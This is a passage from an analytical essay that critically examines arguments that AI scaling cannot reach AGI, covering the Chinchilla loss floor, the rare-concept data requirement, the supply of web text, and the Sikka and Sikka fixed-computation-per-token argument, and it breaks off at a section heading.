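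Coveney and Succi also try to explain why the exponents are small. They associate a neural network's ability to learn with its ability to turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that do not. Such outputs often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and estimating them takes more samples. In their worked example, the relevant spread is a hundred times larger than for a bell curve, so the same accuracy takes 10,000 times as many samples. But the error still falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. The fat tails increase the constant A and leave the exponent at 1/2, so the example doesn't account for an exponent of 0.1.

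### The loss has a floor

A model predicting the rolls of a fair die can do no better than give each face a probability of one sixth, which produces a loss of 1.79. More training cannot lower this loss, and a model that reaches it has nothing left to learn about the die. The irreducible loss of text is the same kind of minimum.

Kaplan and colleagues made this point in the paper that reported the small exponents. They wrote that their trends must eventually level off because language has entropy, a measure of its average unpredictability. They also found that two of their power laws would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, though they considered these numbers uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that the trends would level off at or before that point. Once a curve levels off, they suggested, the loss's distance from its floor is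 a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and even a small reduction in that distance could greatly improve quality.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that includes a floor. They used results from more than 400 training runs and then trained a model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the formula is:

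L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so we can work out what halving its loss would involve:

1. The parameter term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08. The data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.
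2. Half of 1.94 is 0.97, which is below the floor. According to the formula, no amount of parameters and data would achieve it.
3. The reducible part of the loss is about 0.25. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens.
4. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving the reducible part takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much compute.

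The resulting model would have about 540 billion parameters, 17 trillion training tokens and a loss of 1.81. The reducible loss falls with compute with an exponent of about 0.15, three times the figure from 2020. Returns still diminish quickly, and cutting the reducible loss tenfold would take about 3 million times as much compute. That is far less than the factor of 10²⁰, but far more than Monte Carlo needs to cut its error tenfold.

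Later work has changed the formula's constants but kept its form. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted it to a partial reconstruction of the original data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the parameter and data exponents as roughly equal. If both are 0.35, halving the reducible loss takes about 52 times as much compute instead of 91.

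The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a fit for C4, a public collection of web pages. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the best model size is 70 billion parameters under that fit and 40 billion under the original one. The method of measurement affects the constants too. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute should be used to train a model about five times larger on only twice as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' reliance on the early part of training runs.

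The floor, E, is itself an estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues say that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, but a curve fit can't separate true unpredictability from patterns that no model of the same type would learn. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) makes this distinction in a mathematical model, where the floor includes any part of the target that the architecture cannot represent. A sceptic could reasonably argue that some of the 1.69 floor comes from a permanent defect of today's models. That argument would not depend on small exponents, and it would need evidence that people, or some other system, can predict the same text better.

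### Superposition as a source of the exponent

An exponent is more useful for forecasting if we know where it comes from. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) traces it to the way models store information. A model represents each token or concept as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. A space with m dimensions can hold only m vectors at right angles to one another, but a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens and many more concepts. The vectors therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

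Geometry limits how small the interference can be. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the best arrangement leaves a typical squared overlap of about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small artificial network, whose loss fell in proportion to 1/m across a wide range of assumptions about how common each feature was. In four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 in the width. Since the number of parameters grows roughly as the width to the power 2.5, this is an exponent of about 0.36 in parameters, close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

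Their fit also needs a floor, because the losses do not extrapolate to zero at infinite width. The explanation is incomplete, since it covers storage but not the processing in a model's layers, and they say they have not rigorously solved even their artificial model. They suggest that scaling by width is reaching its limits because it is inefficient, and that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

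### The pedestal reply

Succi and Coveney answered the objection about the floor a year after their first paper, in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026), written with the physicist Alex Hansen. They attribute the objection to Liu and colleagues and call the floor a "pedestal". They argue that accounting for it does not make scaling sustainable.

They first appeal to consistency, the requirement that a numerical method's error should approach zero as its resources grow without limit. A loss that never reaches zero would fail this test, and they think anyone who dismisses the problem is giving up a basic scientific standard. But the loss is the entropy of the text plus the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and only the gap is an error. A model that learned the true probabilities exactly would be consistent, and its loss would equal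 the entropy, as with the die.

Succi and colleagues set consistency aside and argue from efficiency. They write the loss as a constant L₀ plus a part that falls as 1/Nᵃ, with a = 1/3 to represent Chinchilla. They then define a running exponent, the percentage by which the total loss falls when N grows by 1%. For large models, this exponent drops from 1/3 to between 0.05 and 0.1, or lower, and they conclude that the Chinchilla exponent is irrelevant at the scale of modern models.

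When N grows by 1%, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a% and the floor does not change. The total loss therefore falls by a × (L − L₀)/L percent, so the running exponent is a(1 − L₀/L). This approaches zero as the loss approaches its floor, however quickly the model is learning what remains. The table uses a floor of 1.69 and a = 1/3.

| Loss | Part above the floor | Running exponent | Resources to halve the loss, if that exponent were constant | Resources to halve the part above the floor |
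|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.38 | 1.69 | 0.167 | 64 times | 8 times |
| 2.50 | 0.81 | 0.108 | 610 times | 8 times |
| 1.94 | 0.25 | 0.043 | 10 million times | 8 times |
| 1.75 | 0.06 | 0.011 | 2 × 10²⁶ times | 8 times |

The fourth column grows enormously while the cost of removing half of the remaining error stays the same. Its figures don't even describe the cost of halving the total loss, which is impossible in every row. Halving a loss of 3.38 would mean reaching the floor exactly, and a model can only approach it. (The last column gives 8 instead of 91 because the formula treats N as a single resource, while compute has to pay for both parameters and data.)

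The calculation explains why the exponents from 2020 and 2022 differ. With a compute exponent of 0.15 in place of 1/3, the running exponent at a loss of 2.5 is 0.05, the value that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Their formula gives losses of about 2.3 to 2.8 for models with 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so their larger models were near that loss. The match is only rough because the two papers used different text and tokens. Still, the small exponents seem to result largely from fitting a pure power law to a curve that has a floor.

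### Intrinsic dimension

Succi and colleagues also argue that small exponents are unavoidable, relying on Sharma and Kaplan's *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). Real data vary in fewer independent ways than their raw format allows. A photograph may have a million pixels, for instance, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise. The number of independent ways the data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d.

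In this account, a network divides the d-dimensional space of data into small regions and fits a simple function in each:

1. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. With d = 10 this is 1,024 times, and with d = 100 it is about 10³⁰ times. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.
2. If the target function is smooth and the network fits a flat, sloping piece in each region, the squared error falls as the fourth power of the width. Halving the width therefore divides the loss by 16.
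3. Combining the two gives a loss that falls as N^(−4/d), which means an exponent of 4/d.

Succi and colleagues conclude from this that any data set with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1 and is "doomed to unsustainability". They put the intrinsic dimension for modern chatbots at about 100, so 4/d is 0.04.

But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, and their conclusion needs an upper bound. If the exponent is at least 4/d, a dimension of 100 implies only that it is at least 0.04, and it could be 0.3. Their derivation also supports only a lower bound, because it uses smoothness to bound the error in each region from above, and an upper bound on the error gives a lower bound on the exponent.

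A network can beat the bound if the target has structure that it can exploit. Suppose a function of 100 variables is a sum of 100 smooth functions of one variable each. A network that learns each of these separately has an exponent of 4, which is 100 times 4/d. The exponent equals 4/d only for a generic function, meaning one without such helpful structure. Wang also attributes the assumption of a generic function to Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Language and reasoning probably have a lot of structure.

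Succi and colleagues take Chinchilla's exponent to be about 1/3 once the pedestal is removed from the loss, which is eight times the 0.04 they would expect from a dimension of 100. So either 4/d is only a lower bound or it doesn't describe language models well. There is little direct evidence for language. In the journal version of their paper, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) plot the intrinsic dimension of GPT-type models only as a lower bound, because measurements of high dimensions are so uncertain.

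Succi and colleagues add that rough data would lower the exponent further, to 4h/d, where h is 1 for a smooth signal and about 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid. They disclaim any direct connection between turbulence and language models and do not measure h for text.

There are also competing theories of where the exponent comes from. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, points out that deep networks learn how to represent their data in addition to approximating functions. In the superposition account, the exponent comes from the geometry of a model's internal vectors and hardly depends on the data.

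Experiments give mixed results on whether the exponent depends on the method. In some studies, only the constants changed. But Wang collects several experiments in which the exponent changed with the architecture or the training method. For example, on artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers, the design behind today's language models. Even a perfectly measured exponent for transformers would therefore not be a lower bound for every way of building AGI, or necessarily for every language model.

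### From loss to capability

A demand function for AGI also needs a target, and neither paper by Succi and Coveney identifies the loss at which a model would count as AGI. Nobody knows that loss, and it could determine whether the required compute is feasible. Under the published Chinchilla fit, reducing the loss above the irreducible floor from 0.25 to 0.2 takes about 4 times as much compute. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 360 times as much, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about a billion times as much.

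It isn't clear that such a number exists, because loss averages over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with whether a model succeeds. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem depends on one token. If a model raises the probability of that token from 10% to 90%, its loss on the token falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0022. The model would now usually solve the problem, but the change would be almost invisible on a scaling curve. Small improvements in loss can also come from better guesses about punctuation or spelling, which would not help solve the problem.

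Coveney and Succi recognise this difficulty. They call loss a "pseudo-metric" and a "rather slippery and ill-defined concept", and they accept that slightly mispredicting the next word often does no harm. They reply that the difference between loss and error would disappear if language models had to perform quantitative scientific tasks. This seems doubtful, since correct scientific work can also take many forms. Two programs may use different variable names and produce identical results. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) uses code as an example of a task where the choice of tokens remains uncertain but perfect reliability is possible in principle, judged by whether the program works. He contrasts it with creative writing, where people disagree about what counts as correct and a permanent gap remains. An irreducible loss of 1.69 per token is therefore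 not an irreducible error rate. But a low loss does not guarantee reliability over a long output, because errors can accumulate.

Researchers have found it harder to predict capability directly than to predict loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP scored close to zero, while the largest model scored 25.9%. Under the published Chinchilla fit, increasing compute from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the total loss by only about 6%. Delphi has its own curve, so that figure is only a rough guide to how little the loss may change while a capability appears.

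A standard fit to the accuracy of models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed the largest model's score by 13 percentage points, and including models with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that even small models got some answers right. A curve fitted to both model size and the amount of help then predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP. So capability may follow regular trends of its own, but the exponent for loss does not determine them. Liu and colleagues also suggest that two models with the same loss could differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning, depending on how they store features.

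Loss becomes harder to predict the further a formula is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula, fitted to small training runs, on runs with up to 1,024 times as much compute. The formula missed the loss on the new runs by roughly 9% on average, about eleven times its error on the runs used for the fit. Nine per cent of Chinchilla's loss is 0.17, which is most of the 0.25 that remained above the floor. Extrapolating by a factor of 10 billion or 10²⁰, as the tenfold reduction in error would require, goes far beyond anything researchers have checked.

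The exponents also describe only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Coveney and Succi limit their analysis to language models trained only this way and say that loss is an even weaker guide to reasoning models. They doubt that reasoning models or agents will avoid the problem as long as they are made from the same components. They do see promise in systems where a language model proposes ideas and other components check them, such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model suggests changes to computer code and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them. The reliability of such a system depends partly on the checking, and the resources needed to get a correct result depend on how many proposals it takes to find one.

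## The argument that each gain needs exponentially more data

Small scaling exponents describe the loss averaged over all text. Another argument concerns how many examples of one particular thing a model needs before it handles that thing well. It usually relies on *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), which found that each equal gain in accuracy corresponded to multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. The paper tested only models that connect images with text, not language models.

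### Counting concepts

A "zero-shot" test measures how well a model performs a task that its developers did not specifically train it to do. The study covers two kinds of model. CLIP models score how well a caption fits an image, and they classify a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each possible label and picking the best match. The other kind, which includes Stable Diffusion, generates images from text. The training data may already contain many pictures of the things in the test, so a high zero-shot score does not prove that a model can generalise.

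To check this, Udandarao and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, such as "tench" (a fish) and "blowing candles". To measure each concept's frequency, they searched the training captions for it, ran an image-tagging model over the training pictures, and counted the image-caption pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, whose training data came from five collections. The four collections used to train the CLIP models ranged from about 3 million to 400 million pairs.

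Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency. In one CLIP model trained on the smallest collection, average accuracy was 14% for concepts with 1 to 10 matches and 44% for concepts with 1,000 to 10,000, a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in frequency. The largest CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs gained about 6 points per tenfold increase. The trend remained when the researchers used training data without the 50 million images most similar to the test images, and it appeared in models trained on synthetic images.

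They then built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. That same largest model scored 73% on ImageNet and 47% on the rare concepts. The best of the 40 models they tested scored 83% and 72%, and more capable models tended to have smaller gaps.

These results compare common concepts with rare ones within a trained model. Udandarao and colleagues did not add examples of a concept and retrain, so part of the trend may exist because rare concepts are harder. Many of the rare ones are bird species or aircraft variants that look much like other species or variants. The researchers also had no theory to explain the trend, and they left open how its slope changes with model size.

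The paper's own figures suggest that a concept's frequency only partly determines accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of one CLIP design, ViT-B-16, when trained on each of three of the collections.

| Training pairs | No matches found | 1–10 matches | 100–1,000 matches | 1,000–10,000 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 4% | 12% | 27% | 39% |
| 12 million | 16% | 26% | 46% | 57% |
| 400 million | 52% | 52% | 61% | 71% |

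The model trained on 400 million pairs did better on concepts with at most ten matches than the model trained on 3 million pairs did on concepts with thousands. It presumably learned about the rare concepts from the rest of its training data. The counting method misses some examples, so the training data may include a concept even when no matches were found. The improvement still took more than a hundred times as much data, but the number of examples a concept needs is clearly not fixed.

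### From captioned images to AGI

The result reached a wider audience as a claim about AI in general. The YouTube channel Computerphile covered it in a video called *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used it against language models in *Breaking news*, a post with a subtitle about casting "serious doubt on the viability of scaling". He concluded that the "exponential greed for data" would eventually exceed the supply, and that AGI needs a different approach. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the space around their training examples.

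That conclusion follows from the results on captioned images only if language models show a similar trend on the abilities that matter for AGI, AGI needs high accuracy on rare things, and developers can't obtain the examples any other way. The first assumption has some support from earlier studies, cited by Udandarao and colleagues, that linked language models' performance on factual questions and arithmetic to how often the relevant terms appeared in training. But recognising eggnog is closer to recalling a fact than to planning or proving something, and their study examined concepts one at a time, so it didn't measure the ability to combine familiar concepts in new ways.

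### What thirty points would cost

Suppose a model's accuracy on a concept is 30% with one example and rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in examples. Going from 60% to 90% then takes 1,000 times as many examples (10 × 10 × 10). The error falls from 40% to 10%, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 0.2. The 10-point gains can't continue for long, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

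Suppose also that concepts follow a Zipf distribution, in which the concept of rank r appears 1/r times as often as the most common one. A corpus with a million concepts and a million examples of the most common one then contains about 14.4 million examples in total.

| Rank of concept | Examples | Accuracy | Corpus needed for 90%, if it grows evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 90% | 14.4 million examples |
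| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 14.4 billion examples |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 30% | 14.4 trillion examples |

The last column assumes that developers collect web data without selecting for particular concepts. To get 1,000 times as many examples of one concept, they have to collect 1,000 times as much of everything. If they could add only the missing 999,000 examples of the thousandth concept, the corpus would grow by just 7%. Targeted collection helps much less if every concept has to reach 90%. A million examples of each of a million concepts is a trillion examples, about a fourteenth of what unselective collection would require.

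The amount of data needed also depends on how much rare concepts count toward the target. In the original corpus, average accuracy is 34% if every concept counts equally and 61% if concepts count in proportion to how often they appear. A system doesn't need to score 100% on either measure to match people, since most people would struggle to identify a Cassin's finch or an Airbus A310, both of which are in the rare-concept test.

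### The stock of text

The best-known estimate of supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, who work with the research institute Epoch AI. Their first version forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that they later moved the date back, partly because developers had learned to make better use of the same text. The 2024 revision estimates the stock as follows:

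1. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
2. Developers can use between 10% and 40% of this without seriously harming performance.
3. Training on the same text several times is worth up to about five times as much text.

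Epoch AI put the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2028 as the median date for using the whole stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date would be about a year earlier if developers trained small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

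Demand grows so quickly that errors in the estimated stock have a limited effect on the date. Doubling the stock would postpone it by less than ten months. In the invented example, twenty times as much data raises accuracy by only 13 points, from 60% to 73%. If that slope held for the abilities AGI needs, web text alone would not be nearly enough.

The forecast period has now begun, and recent accounts, such as one by Silicon Canals, still repeat the estimate of 300 trillion tokens. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said new models had fallen short of expectations, and that all three companies were shifting effort from pretraining towards fine-tuning and longer computation when models answer. A shortage of data could explain this, as could the ordinary flattening of the loss curve.

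Villalobos and colleagues expect that public human text can't sustain scaling beyond this decade. But they think developers will probably find other sources of data before then, and they don't expect AI progress to stop when the text runs out.

### More from the same text

Repeating data is the simplest way to get more training from it, but this helps only up to a point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can become when text is scarce and computation is unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, repeating the text too many times increased the loss on new text, because the model was memorising its training data. Making the model too large also increased the loss.

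They found two remedies. One was to use up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. The other was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The best loss under the standard recipe was 3.75. They estimated that stronger weight decay could lower it to 3.43, and adding ensembling could lower it to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that last figure.

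The estimates of 3.43 and 3.17 are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the 3.17 also assumes infinitely many of them. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained performed as well as training on 3.75 times as much text would. Its five models had 7 billion parameters in total, whereas the usual compute-efficient rule would suggest about 10 million for so little text. So the method saves data by using a great deal of computation. They later compressed an ensemble of eight models into a single model an eighth of its size and kept 83% of the benefit.

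The largest test used 1.6 billion tokens, nearly 10,000 times fewer than the largest training sets of 2024. As the amount of text increased, the fitted curves for the different recipes fell at almost the same rate, which suggests that the saving stays at about a factor of five at any scale. In the invented example, a factor of five adds 7 points. The saving would delay running out of text by about two years but would not change the shape of the demand curve.

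Kim and colleagues report a larger data saving in mathematics. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble because the 73-billion-token run used default settings. Even without an ensemble, smaller batches and repeated data raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

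Researchers are still improving these methods. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that earlier recipes for scarce data can make the loss rise as compute increases. They fitted rules for adjusting weight decay and other settings as models grow, and also used ensembling. With 100 million tokens, also a very small corpus, their recipe lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier recipes, and the loss kept falling as they added compute.

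### Choosing and making examples

Developers can also change the web's mixture of common and rare concepts, as MetaCLIP, one of the collections in the rare-concept test, does. The larger CLIP model discussed above scored 47% on rare concepts after training on 400 million ordinary web pairs and 51% with about 2 billion. A model of the same size scored 53% after training on 400 million rebalanced pairs. Rebalancing therefore helped more than using about five times as much data in this case, though the smallest of the three model sizes did slightly better with the 2 billion ordinary pairs. For text, Villalobos and colleagues judge that data selection brings modest gains, and they cite a study where pruning helped less than tripling the data.

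Synthetic data could be far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the rarer parts of the original distribution, which researchers call model collapse. This is a particular problem here because it is rare examples that are in short supply.

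Mixing real and generated text can avoid the collapse. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did better than the first. The generated text added no new information about the world, so it must have helped the new model extract more from the original text.

Synthetic data can add something new when a program can check it. AlphaGeometry learned to solve difficult geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lets a model produce its own training material. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, think that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions to build on. They are sceptical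 of scaling general-purpose models and warn that synthetic data generated blindly by another language model often leads to collapse. Yet they propose training small language models on examples generated from formal logic, databases of verified relations and similar structures. It is still unclear whether that works in fields without reliable checks, and this seems to be the main uncertainty about synthetic data.

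### Learning from fewer examples

Sceptics often point out that people need far less data than language models. Belova and colleagues attribute this to abstraction, in which people learn reusable concepts and rules and recombine them, so they don't need an example of every combination.

Even on the generous assumption that someone hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years, they take in about 220 million words, or 270 million tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 55,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues started with a corpus of 200 million tokens, close to the human figure, and estimated that even with unlimited computation the loss would be 3.17, far above the floor of about 1.9 in their fitted curves. So current methods seem to make poor use of a human-sized amount of text.

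Word counts are an imperfect basis for comparing people with language models. People also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, and their brains start with biases from evolution. A language model learns a range of facts and languages that no single person knows, so some of its extra text goes toward breadth that AGI might not need. An adult who learns economics from a few books already has years of language and experience to draw on, much as a pretrained model draws on its earlier training when it continues training on mathematics.

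Human learning is also evidence against the strongest version of the data argument. If people reach human-level ability with a few hundred million words and their other experience, no law of learning requires trillions of examples. This supports Marcus's view that a more efficient method is possible, but it doesn't follow that researchers would have to abandon language models to find one.

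## The argument from fixed computation per token

The arguments from scaling exponents and from data concern the resources needed for training. Once trained, a model does only a limited amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that because of this limit, language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or verify that someone else has carried them out correctly. They extend both conclusions to agents, programs that use a language model to take actions with little or no human supervision.

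The feasible budget here is the number of operations the model performs, and the demand is the number the task requires. Sikka and Sikka don't discuss AGI, but they suggest thinking of a model's "intelligence" as bounded by this budget. Anyone who uses the argument against AGI has to add the premise that AGI must perform tasks requiring more operations than the budget allows.

### Operations in one pass

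A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers. Attention compares every token in the input with every other, so an input of N tokens takes about N² comparisons. Each comparison takes d multiplications, which makes about N²·d operations in total. The model also multiplies each token's vector by large matrices of parameters, which takes about N·d² operations. Sikka and Sikka mention the N·d² term but drop it, reasoning that inputs are usually long.

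They report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input, regardless of its content. That model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so N²·d is about 888,000, which is too low by a factor of 123,000. The measured figure is within 0.1% of two operations per input token for each of the model's 3.21 billion parameters. Reading a prompt once and producing a single next token usually takes about that many operations, so the measurement seems to cover one pass through the network and not a whole answer.

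They claim in Theorem 1 that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate" in response. (O(n³) means that the number of steps grows no faster than n³.) They define hallucination broadly enough to include a correct answer if the model didn't properly carry out the task. So a correct answer can't count against the theorem unless someone also shows how the model reached it.

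Theorem 1 is asymptotic, and at ordinary prompt lengths constant factors make the model's operation count larger than the task's. With a 10,000-token prompt, the Llama model performs at least 80 trillion operations in one pass, while a task that takes n³ steps needs at most a trillion. Even if n equals the prompt length N, the prompt must exceed 100,000 tokens before the task needs more operations than the model performs.

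### The time hierarchy theorem

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it states that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. More precisely, if g(n) is a reasonable time limit that grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within time g(n) but not within time f(n).

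The proof is diagonal:

1. Write a program D that takes the code of another program P, followed by any amount of padding, as its input.
2. D simulates P on that same input for up to g(n) steps. If P answers yes, D answers no, and vice versa.
3. Suppose some program Q solves the same problem as D within time f. Give D the code of Q with enough padding for the simulation to finish in time. D then gives the opposite answer to Q, so Q doesn't solve the same problem after all.

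The theorem is correct, and it implies that a model limited to one pass must fail on some problems. But it does not identify which everyday problems need more than a given amount of time. For instance, the familiar figure of n³ steps for multiplying two n-by-n matrices describes the schoolbook method, and Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81.

The theorem also applies to every other machine with a time limit. A laptop or a person limited to n² steps cannot solve every problem that takes n³ steps. To make this an argument about language models in particular, Sikka and Sikka need the models' time limit to be unusually tight and the tasks that exceed it to matter.

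### Lists, matrices and salesmen

Sikka and Sikka's first example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n, which takes about nᵏ steps. No computer can do this for large k, because the list is too long. For a short list, a language model performs one pass for each token it writes, so its computation grows with the list. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model can't work out how many such strings exist, but the number is nᵏ. For strings of 20 binary digits, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which takes a few multiplications to compute.

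Sikka and Sikka compare the n³ operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices with the N²·d operations available to the model, but n is the size of each matrix and N is the number of tokens in the prompt. The two matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least about 2n² tokens. That makes n³ at most about 0.35 × N^1.5, which grows more slowly than N². For example, two 100-by-100 matrices occupy at least 20,000 tokens and take a million multiplications, while N²·d for the Llama model is more than a trillion. By Sikka and Sikka's own count, the model always has more operations available than it needs. It may still get the product wrong, but not for lack of operations. The same correction applies to another of their examples, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a network, if the prompt gives the distances as an n-by-n table.

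The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits n cities and returns to the start. Sikka and Sikka consider an agent that has to verify that a proposed route is the shortest. Comparing every route means examining (n − 1)!/2 of them, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. They specify that the agent may not use bounds, heuristics or other approximations. But an exact method from the 1960s also avoids most of the comparisons, by storing the best way to visit each subset of the cities. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or 400 million for 20 cities. The number of steps still grows exponentially, and the shortest route is a fair example of an answer that is hard to check.

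Sikka and Sikka then argue that if a task takes n³ steps or more, verifying the result takes at least as long in general, so one agent can't reliably check another's work. Hillel Wayne, a software engineer, replies on the forum Lobsters that they confuse the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to verify a solution. He gives NP-complete problems as an example of the difference.

Sikka and Sikka's own example, matrix multiplication, can also be checked with less computation than the schoolbook method takes to produce the answer. To check a claimed product C of two n × n matrices A and B, one can choose a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the test detects it at least half the time, so 20 repetitions with new random vectors miss an error less than once in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 repetitions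 take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

### One answer, many passes

Wayne mainly objects that Sikka and Sikka treat the computation for one token as the computation for a whole answer. He compares this to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. A processor runs for many cycles, and a language model produces many tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next.

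After reading the prompt, the Llama model performs about 6.4 billion operations for each further token, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer takes about 6.4 trillion, roughly sixty times the figure that Sikka and Sikka measured. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text before its answer, can perform many more operations.

They consider this reply when discussing reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, and doubt it for two reasons. The first is that each step is still subject to the same limit. But a long computation can consist entirely of small steps. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves one square at each step. Their second reason is that models have too few tokens for many complex tasks, and they cite a study in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models failed on harder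 puzzles. This concern is reasonable, but it is about the price and length of chains of thought, which can change, and the time hierarchy theorem doesn't help to estimate either.

Writing out every step is also very inefficient. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices in a chain of thought might take ten million tokens, each requiring billions of operations, while an ordinary program could finish in milliseconds. A model that can write and run such a program doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Vishal Sikka accepts this kind of solution, and Futurism quotes him telling Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The paper also acknowledges that several models working together can do more than one. Yet Theorem 1 explicitly covers agents based on language models, and agents usually have such components.

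### What transformers can compute

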